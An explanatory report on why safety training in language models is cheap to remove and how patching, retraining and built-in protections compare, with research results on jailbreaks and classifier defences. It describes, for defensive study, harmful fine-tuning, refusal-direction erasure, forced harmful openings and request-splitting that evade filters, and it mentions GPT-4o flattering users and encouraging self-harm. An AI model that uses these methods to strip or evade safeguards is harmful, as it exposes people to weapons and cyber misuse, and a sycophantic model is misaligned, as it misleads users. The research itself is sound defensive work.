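# How long safety fixes to language models last: patching, retraining and protection built into the weights

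## Safety training, jailbreaks and what it means for a fix to last

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn is dangerous. Developers therefore train them to decline certain requests, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. That training often fails. A clever prompt can get past it, and anyone able to train the model a little further can remove it. Developers can block each attack as it comes to light, train the model on the attacks they know of, or try to build in protection that survives changes to the model. The choice has grown more pressing. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that models are starting to cross the thresholds at which their own developers rate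 them as high-risk.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and correct the weights when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and little tendency to refuse requests.

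Fine-tuning is further training of that network on a smaller, chosen set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to make the model helpful, partly by training it on good answers and partly by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. This stage also includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training changes the model's outputs far more than the information stored in the network, which is one reason others can undo it so cheaply.

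A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards without changing its weights. A universal jailbreak is one that an attacker can reuse on most harmful requests in a domain. Tampering means changing the model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers computed as it processes text) to disable the safeguards. The most common form is harmful fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests.

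Many providers use safety classifiers rather than rely on the model's own refusals. These are separate models that check the inputs, the outputs or the activations and block harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rebuilt such a system. The older version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, and attackers learned to obtain answers that looked harmless when read without the question. The newer version evaluates the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. To save computation, a small test on the model's activations screens all traffic, and a more computationally demanding combination of classifiers examines only the exchanges that the first test flags. Every classifier also needs a threshold for blocking. A stricter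 threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions, an error known as over-refusal.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, whereas a classifier is separate from them. This difference matters a great deal when an attacker has a copy of the weights, but hardly matters when the attacker can only type prompts, since either safeguard can stop the answer.

### Who attacks, and what the defender can still change

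The weakest attacker can only send prompts, as can anyone using a closed model, which people reach only through its provider's app or programming interface. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, explains that the developer of a closed model can still change it, restrict access to it or withdraw it, and can see who uses it and for what. The defender can therefore change everything, including the attacker's account, overnight and for all users at once. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to show what a provider can do while it keeps the weights to itself.

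An attacker can do more as a customer of a fine-tuning service. Some providers let customers upload examples and then use a version of a closed model trained on them, so the customer can change the weights without ever holding them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to undo a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The provider can still screen the uploaded data, alter the training procedure so that safety behaviour survives, or repair the model afterwards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the last two defences depend on central control over fine-tuning, and that customers can craft data that gets past the screening.

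The strongest attackers are those who have the model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on private or rented machines and alter it in any way, without a provider monitoring them. Casper and colleagues note that such a user can trivially switch off an external filter, because the filter is a separate program running alongside the model. The developer can publish a safer version, but the attacker need not install it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users but does little to stop anyone who has kept a copy or can find one elsewhere. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI could not have rolled it back as it did GPT-4o. Theft would put a closed model in the same position, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented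 case as of December 2025.

Each of these attackers can also do whatever the weaker ones can, so a safeguard that fails against a prompt gives no protection against someone who has the weights. A few minutes of training may still remove a safeguard that no prompt can bypass.

### Three fixes for one flaw

Suppose a model refuses a plain request for instructions on making a nerve agent but answers when the request is framed as fiction. The developer learns of this from a few conversations.

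A patch is a fix aimed at the discovered attack, usually an update to a filter around the model. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure that providers could follow. The provider watches for new jailbreaks and collects a few examples of each. A language model then writes many variations that keep the style of the attack but change the harmful subject. The experiments used a thousand variations for each type of attack. The provider trains the input filter on these, mixed with ordinary queries so that it does not start blocking harmless requests, such as a novelist's. The filter now blocks the nerve-agent story, but the weights of the model behind it are unchanged.

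Retraining, also called adversarial training, means updating the model's weights on discovered or simulated attacks. Here the developer would gather or generate many requests disguised as fiction, pair them with refusals and fine-tune the model on them. Any copy of the updated model then includes the trained refusals. But developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of "cat and mouse" in which developers update their models and attackers look for new weaknesses.

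Structural protection is a safeguard meant to hold because of how the weights were formed, without an outside filter. The developer might leave nerve-agent chemistry out of the pretraining data, so that the model lacks the knowledge whether the request is put plainly or as a story. Or it might adjust the pretrained model's weights so that later attempts to restore the harmful behaviour fail or take a very long time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making removal take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. However, Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make the work sufficiently laborious.

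Retraining and hardening overlap somewhat, because some hardening methods also train against simulated attacks. Ordinary retraining prepares the model for hostile prompts, whereas hardening prepares it for someone who will change its weights.

| Fix | Attacker with prompts only | Customer of a fine-tuning service | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Must find a wording that the new filter misses | Meets the same filter, if the provider keeps it around the customised model | Runs the model without the filter |
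| Retraining | Must find a disguise unlike those in the training examples | Can try to train the refusals away, if the data passes screening | Can train the refusals away unobserved |
| Structural protection | Should find little to extract | Must restore the knowledge or behaviour under the provider's eye | Must restore it too, limited only by money, data and skill |

### Measuring how long a safeguard holds

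Durability is how much attacker time, money, querying or training a safeguard withstands before it fails. Researchers measure it in several units, which are not interchangeable.

The most common figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It is strictly a measure of how often a safeguard fails, and it says something about durability only when the number of attempts comes with it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out the usual definition. For n requests, with up to K attempts at each:

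attack success rate = (requests with at least one success in K attempts) / n

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, repeating the same attack 90 times gives about a 60% chance of at least one success.

The measured success rate depends just as heavily on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested one class of attack, translation into rarely used languages, on three small open-weight models with 50 requests each. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150, or 96.0%. A language model that scored the content of the answers counted four, or 2.7%. Of 50 final responses the researchers examined from one model, 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

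Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had designed a score with this problem in mind. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

StrongREJECT score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Refusals and fluent nonsense both score 0. An answer with a 4 for specificity and a 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.5. Compared with human raters, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on the 0 to 1 scale, while the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by 0.01. The average score is not a success rate, and very different dangers can produce the same average. An average of 0.5 may mean that the model answered half the requests perfectly and refused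 the rest, or that it gave mediocre answers to all of them.

Tampering with a model to remove its safeguards can also ruin its general abilities. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the highest StrongREJECT score that an attack reaches while the model loses no more than 10% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

The hours of expert work needed to break a fix are closer to the ordinary meaning of durability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. The UK government's announcement of that work, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the same improvement as a rise from minutes to several hours. Such numbers depend on the experts and their tools. Cunningham and colleagues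 report that participants in their paid testing programme found no jailbreak that worked fully on every target question against one version of their system, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with automated tools and much effort. The numbers also depend on whether they count the time until a break or the total time testers spent. The 1,700 hours that Cunningham and colleagues give for their final system are the total for many people working on many ideas.

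Dollar figures are perhaps the most misleading basis for comparing attacks. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker with their own toolkit would spend between $58 and more than $14,000 on random search before finding one universal jailbreak, which they define as an attack that succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. (Others use a different threshold, such as a simple majority.) The upper figure is a statistical lower bound for models on which the search found nothing. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cautions that the estimates measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. These are costs of searching for a prompt, whereas the $0.20 for fine-tuning through OpenAI's service is the cost of a training run. So is the sum of under $200 for which, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026),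 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B. The two training costs aren't directly comparable either, because they come from different models and training methods. Although the open-weight figure is the higher of the two, it therefore doesn't refute the claim in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public.

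Researchers often measure resistance to tampering by the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands, where one step is a single update of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues observe that running several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether collecting the training data would delay an attacker much longer. The amount of training in a given number of steps also depends on the size of the batches and of each update. Step counts don't apply to attackers who can only send prompts, because they can't fine-tune the model.

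These measures can't be converted into one another. A model that blocks every attack on a fixed list of old ones may still be broken by an expert within hours, and a model that has withstood a thousand hours of prompting by experts may stop refusing after one inexpensive training run. Anyone who claims that a fix lasts has to specify the attacker, the unit of measurement and the point at which the tester counted the safeguard as broken.

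Researchers disagree about which fixes last, against which attackers, and for how long. Some favor patching each flaw soon after it is found, and others favor retraining the model on known attacks. Those concerned with open weights would harden the model after pretraining or keep dangerous knowledge out of its training. More pessimistic researchers think no safeguard inside the model can last once a determined attacker has the weights.

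## Why ordinary safety training is cheap to remove

Nobody in this dispute claims that ordinary refusal training survives an attacker who can train the model further. Researchers disagree about whether a better kind of training would, and the answer depends on why ordinary training is so easy to remove. They have proposed four explanations. More than one may be true, but they lead to quite different advice for developers.

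### The first fine-tuning experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported the ten-example attack, which cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They used the service to fine-tune the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and also fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning.

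| Extra training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

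Training Llama on ten harmful examples took only five weight updates. Meta and OpenAI had used thousands or millions of examples to train their models to refuse. OpenAI's screening of customers' data did not stop any of the attacks.

The two bottom rows are in some ways more troubling, because they describe customers who meant no harm. Anyone who adapts a model to a routine task may weaken its refusals without noticing. Mixing refusal examples into the new data reduced the damage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 100 refusal examples to the 100 harmful ones lowered the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding 1,000 to Alpaca lowered it from 31.8% to 22.1%. Both figures are still well above the model's original rate.

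Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that even a large model's safety training can be removed cheaply. Their budget of under $200 covered both writing the training data and renting a single graphics processor. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the altered one refused five. The altered model also scored slightly higher than the original on two tests of general ability.

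The cost soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing refusals from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Only one person has to do the work, because the result fits in a file under 100 megabytes that others can add to their own copies of the model. Researchers have since tried tampering on many more models, including 21 in one 2026 benchmark.

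### Refusal in the first few words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens already written. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training changes little beyond the first few of these choices. They call this shallow safety alignment. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

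P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer to zero by reducing only the probability of its first token. The probability of the rest of the answer, given that token, may stay close to 1, in which case anything that gets the model past the first token leads it to give the whole harmful answer.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To measure the effect of these openings, researchers forced base models, which have had no refusal training, to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma-7B. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining rarely go on to help, so refusal training needs to supply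 only the opening.

The researchers then measured the change at each position in an answer with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At position k it is

KL(k) = Σ p_trained(v) × log [p_trained(v) / p_base(v)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, and both models have just read the request and the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer. A value of zero means that refusal training has changed nothing at that point. In both the Llama and the Gemma models the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

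Fine-tuning attacks also mainly affect the opening tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the model's predictions for those tokens changed most, and six updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. They suspect that harmless data weakens safety training in a similar way. Chat models learn to assign very high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas responses in ordinary datasets tend to go straight to the answer. The first updates therefore make large corrections to the opening tokens, which may also disturb refusals. The timing is consistent with this explanation. When the training data was a set of dialogue summaries, the attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten updates and rose only to 25.5% after more than 600.

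If safety training is easy to remove because it is shallow, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues wrote recovery examples, in which an answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal after up to 100 tokens. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples for 256 harmful requests, along with harmless material to keep the model useful.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success rate, original model | Success rate, after recovery examples |
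|---|---|---|
| Forcing the answer to open with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forcing the answer to open with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a computer-optimised string to the prompt | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The model's general quality fell slightly, with evaluators preferring its answers to a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The remedy works well against accidental damage and attacks that force the first words of an answer, but poorly against someone who deliberately tries to remove the refusals.

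A second remedy penalised changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. It held the success rate of the 100-example attack to 4.6%. An equally strong penalty on every token also stopped the attack, but it interfered with learning from harmless data. Accuracy on a mathematics task was only 2.1%, against 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, although the losses on two other tasks were much smaller. The success of a strong penalty on the opening tokens alone is good evidence that the refusals depend on them. The penalty is useful as a defence only to a provider that runs the fine-tuning, since someone with the weights would leave it out.

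### Why training stops at the opening

Ordinary safety training is easy to remove partly because the training data never shows the model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse to continue. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the trainer to penalise.

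Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation from the mathematics of training. Each update corrects the model according to how poorly it predicted the next token. Once an answer has begun "I cannot help with", a base model already predicts the rest of the refusal fairly well, which leaves little to correct. They prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, then

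size of the training signal at later positions < C × √(2ε)

where the signal is the gradient of the next-token probabilities and C is a constant. As ε shrinks, so does the signal. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value the bound is simply C, which rules out nothing. The theorem thus covers an idealised case, and the measured rise is the better evidence.

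Bach, Nguyen and colleagues give a related explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a 2026 conference paper. They point out that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many parts of the answer. They also repeated the KL measurement on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found about 1.8 at the start of an answer and about 0.5 some twenty tokens in. Their remedy trains against tokens to which the base model still gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut the success rate of forced openings from 23.0% to 0.5%, only slightly better than the 0.8% they obtained with recovery examples. After harmless fine-tuning, the two remedies scored the same.

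Making refusal training reach deeper into an answer may be the wrong goal, however. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusal. They therefore propose training models to recover at any point in an answer, and their first version of this training improved resistance to such insertions.

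Of the four explanations, this one has held up best. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallowness as an established property of current models. Its designers work with that property by replacing the fragile opening phrase with an explicit decision about the request, which then governs the answer. Changes to the training also have the effect the explanation predicts. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training delivered in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as a standard method, and 2.7 times as strongly between token positions 20 and 100.

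### A few internal features

Another group of researchers looked at the activations. At any point in the network these form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a position in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, and subtracted:

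r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The result, r, is a direction in that space. In all 13 open-weight chat models studied, with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this one direction made the model stop refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, one model declined on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

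An attacker with the weights can make the erasure permanent without further training or harmful examples. This attack succeeded on 79.2% of a standard set of 159 harmful requests against Qwen 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Against Llama-2 7B, it succeeded on only 22.6% with the default system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's request) but on 79.9% without it, and anyone running their own copy can remove that prompt.

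Later work has confirmed that the refusal direction exists but cast doubt on whether there is only one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports extracting it again from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checking the effects of adding and removing it. But *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions able to control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Pushing a model along any of them still has much the same effect, apparently because the categories share a core of features. It is therefore safer to say that a few features control refusal than that one direction does.

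Suppressing refusal does not necessarily remove the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. *Minionese* also describes 2025 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate activation directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal disappeared but the activations still marked the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, when read at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The signal is much weaker when read in the text of the answer itself.

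A provider can use that signal by running a classifier on the model's activations, which may catch an exchange that the model failed to refuse. This does little against someone who has the weights, because they can run the model without the classifier. Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged, so their result does not establish how much of the signal would survive harmful fine-tuning.

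### A thin layer over unchanged abilities

The third explanation is that fine-tuning leaves a model's abilities intact and adds a small adjustment on top. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, call this adjustment a wrapper. They worked with very small models whose abilities they could specify in advance. They took models that had learned to count how often one letter occurred in a string and fine-tuned them to count a different letter. The models appeared to lose the first skill, but in some of them, deleting between 5 and 15 neurons brought it back, which suggests that those neurons had been hiding it. Fine-tuning with larger updates changed the underlying computation more, though only in some conditions.

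They also ran a test closer to refusal, using models that write children's stories. They trained the models to include plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. Afterward, one model put twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a comparison model that had seen none in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 updates, the first model included them in 56% of its stories and the comparison model in 31%. After 300 updates, the figures were 69% and 44%. The first model did better because it had kept the skill that the comparison model had to learn.

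Findings about plot twists may not apply to nerve agents, and nobody can inspect a frontier model as completely as a toy model that counts letters, so the evidence for large models is less direct. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the same argument about large models, based on research on reasoning in which reward-based training seemed to change how often a model used its existing abilities without creating new ones. The 2023 experiments are perhaps more persuasive, because ten examples cannot have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo how to answer hundreds of requests across 11 kinds of misuse. The model must already have had most of the relevant knowledge.

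### Drifting back to the pretraining data

The last explanation concerns quantity. Developers pretrain a model on vastly more text than they use for safety training, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to return the model to the behaviour it learned from the larger set. They treat the model as a program that compresses its training data, and derive a rule for how much worse it fits each dataset i when a small amount of new data disturbs it. They compare the rule to springs joined end to end:

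F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of the dataset, ΔKLᵢ is the change in the model's distance from it, and F is the same for every dataset, like the force on each spring in a chain. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens by 10,000 times the change in its fit to the pretraining data.

The researchers trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started with higher safety scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If that pattern continues to frontier scale, the problem will get worse as models improve.

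The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model learns all of them together, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes last. The largest model in these tests of reversal had 7 billion parameters. The main experiment also seems to conflict with the spring formula, which treats a larger safety dataset as a stiffer spring. Models with more safety data should therefore have changed less, but they lost their safety behaviour faster. Ji and colleagues argue that these models had moved further from their pretrained state and so had further to return. That may be right, but it makes the formula a poor guide to how much safety data would be enough. None of the 2026 papers above tests the spring explanation directly, so it is the least secure of the four.

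### Would more safety training help?

If refusal is shallow, training on more examples of the usual kind will do little, because there is already almost nothing to correct in the later tokens of a refusal. A different kind of example should help, and recovery examples did. Of the explanations, this one offers the most hope of fixing the problem by training.

The work on internal features suggests that extra training would help if it spread refusal over many independent features, because an attacker who erased one would still face the others. Some spreading seems to happen already, since different categories have separate directions. But those directions share a core, so an attacker may not have to erase them one at a time.

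On the thin-layer account, more refusal training can at best thicken the layer. The dangerous ability stays underneath, and a short run of fine-tuning uncovers it. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need methods that delete unsafe abilities. The same reasoning supports filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues are more pessimistic. On their account, a modest increase in safety training could make safety drop more sharply under later fine-tuning, and only safety data on roughly the scale of pretraining would make the safe behavior last.

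The recovery-example experiment is relevant to this disagreement because it gave a finished model additional safety training and then attacked it. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples succeeded 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the model without the extra training. This suggests that more safety training doesn't always make the fall worse, at least when the added training is of a different kind. However, the attack still succeeded more than half the time with only 100 examples, and the result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model.

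## The case for patching quickly after each discovery

Developers who favour patching assume that attackers will keep getting through even with better training, so they try to shorten the time for which any one attack works. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers have publicly broken some of the most advanced defences for language models within hours of release. In computer vision, a decade of work and thousands of papers on similar attacks have brought what the researcher Nicholas Carlini called "limited progress". A developer who can't build a model that resists every jailbreak can still watch for new ones and block each class soon after it appears.

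This view favours repairing the filter. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, point out that retraining a large model is expensive to repeat, and that a model relying on refusals trained into its weights has no other defence once someone gets past them. A guard model that runs alongside the main model can be much smaller. Theirs has 1.7 billion parameters, and they can adapt it to a new threat within a day.

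### From one example to a thousand

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on six published jailbreak strategies, ranging from encoded requests to conversations that escalate over many turns. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represented a provider's product, each behind Llama Guard 2, an input filter from Meta. For each strategy, the provider saw only one successful jailbreak before generating its 1,000 variants and fine-tuning the filter. The harmless queries in the training mix came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. After training, the researchers reset the blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate on ordinary queries unchanged.

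The researchers then attacked again with harmful requests that were new to the filter. The success rate fell by an average of 99.6% when the attacker used the same strategies, and by 93.6% when the attacker altered them, for instance by switching to a different code. These are relative reductions, so an attack that had worked half the time would work about 0.2% of the time after the patch, or 3.2% in its altered form.

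Much of the benefit came from the thousand variants. A filter trained only on repeated copies of the single observed example let through an average of 12% of attacks of both kinds, while one trained on the full set let through about 1.3%. The researchers also tried four simpler patches. One, a set of rules that match text patterns, did well against the original strategies but lost much more of its effect against the altered ones. When attacks are altered, a filter that learns their style seems to stay more effective than one that matches their wording.

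Two features of the design make these results look better. The harmless queries used for training and for measuring refusals came from the same collection, which Peng and colleagues accept partly explains the low refusal rate. The altered strategies also existed before the patch, so nobody designed them by studying the patched filter, as an adaptive attacker would. The 93.6% is therefore a fair estimate of how well a patch works against an obvious next variation, but it probably overstates how well it would work against a determined attacker.

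### Noticing the attack

The procedure starts from a jailbreak the provider has already seen. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise harmful answers after the model sends them, using a review too slow or too costly to run while the user waits. In the experiment, an automated judge identified the harmful answers, and the researchers assumed its verdicts were correct. A real provider has to find the few successful attacks among millions of conversations, and may find them late or never.

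Ming and colleagues describe how one company goes about it. Sangfor, a Chinese security firm, sells a guard model that screens its customers' traffic. Its update system converts each conversation x into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how far that list is from the ten most similar examples in the guard's training data:

novelty(x) = average of [1 − similarity(x, neighbour)] over the ten nearest neighbours

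The system sets aside conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores. If 30 or more form a cluster, staff review it and decide whether it represents a new kind of harm. This works for unfamiliar subjects, such as requests for help with gambling. New jailbreak techniques are too varied to detect automatically with any reliability, so staff collect them from customers' reports, internal exercises, research papers and security forums.

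Once staff confirm a threat, AI agents take over. They write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and give more weight to cases that the current guard gets wrong. Without the harmless half, a guard trained on attacks in classical Chinese, for example, would soon block everything in classical Chinese. A full cycle takes 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Over two months from April 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. This is the best evidence that fast patching works outside a laboratory, but the count leaves out any attack that Sangfor's staff and software missed.

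Some researchers would also automate the search for new jailbreaks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that periodically searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and papers and adds what it finds to its reference material. Such a filter can keep up with the research literature, but it will miss a method that an attacker keeps private until someone else publishes it.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

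Anthropic designed its classifiers so that its staff could revise them quickly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which subjects are permitted and which are restricted. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers in every category. Other programs translate and rephrase this material, or disguise it as known jailbreaks do, and the classifiers train on the result. To address a new danger, the developer edits the rules and regenerates the training data.

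Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to break it and offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Many of the better attempts reworded a question until it looked innocent, or produced answers so long that they picked up points from the automated grader.

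The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and had more detailed rules about harmless subjects. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, and it cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Human experts spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the newer version had faced only automated tests, so these results don't show that a filter with few false alarms can withstand expert attack. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that bug bounty participants found one universal jailbreak of the first-generation system.

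### The two-stage successor

The attacks that Cunningham and colleagues had found included disguised answers and harmful requests split into harmless-looking pieces. Blocking particular examples would not have helped much against these attacks, so the team redesigned the system to have one classifier read the question and answer together.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much these attacks reduce the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. This gives some support to patching, since closing the easy routes leaves attackers with methods that make the model worse at the task they want done. However, the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage, as the researchers themselves warn.

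Reading both sides of every exchange with a capable classifier raised computing costs by half. The final version therefore begins with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations that the main model has already produced and so costs almost nothing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on a small Claude model. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores:

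final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A flag from the probe only triggers a second check, so the designers could make the probe sensitive without annoying many users. Combining the scores also helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk flaw is an attack that drew answers to more than five of the target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

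| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

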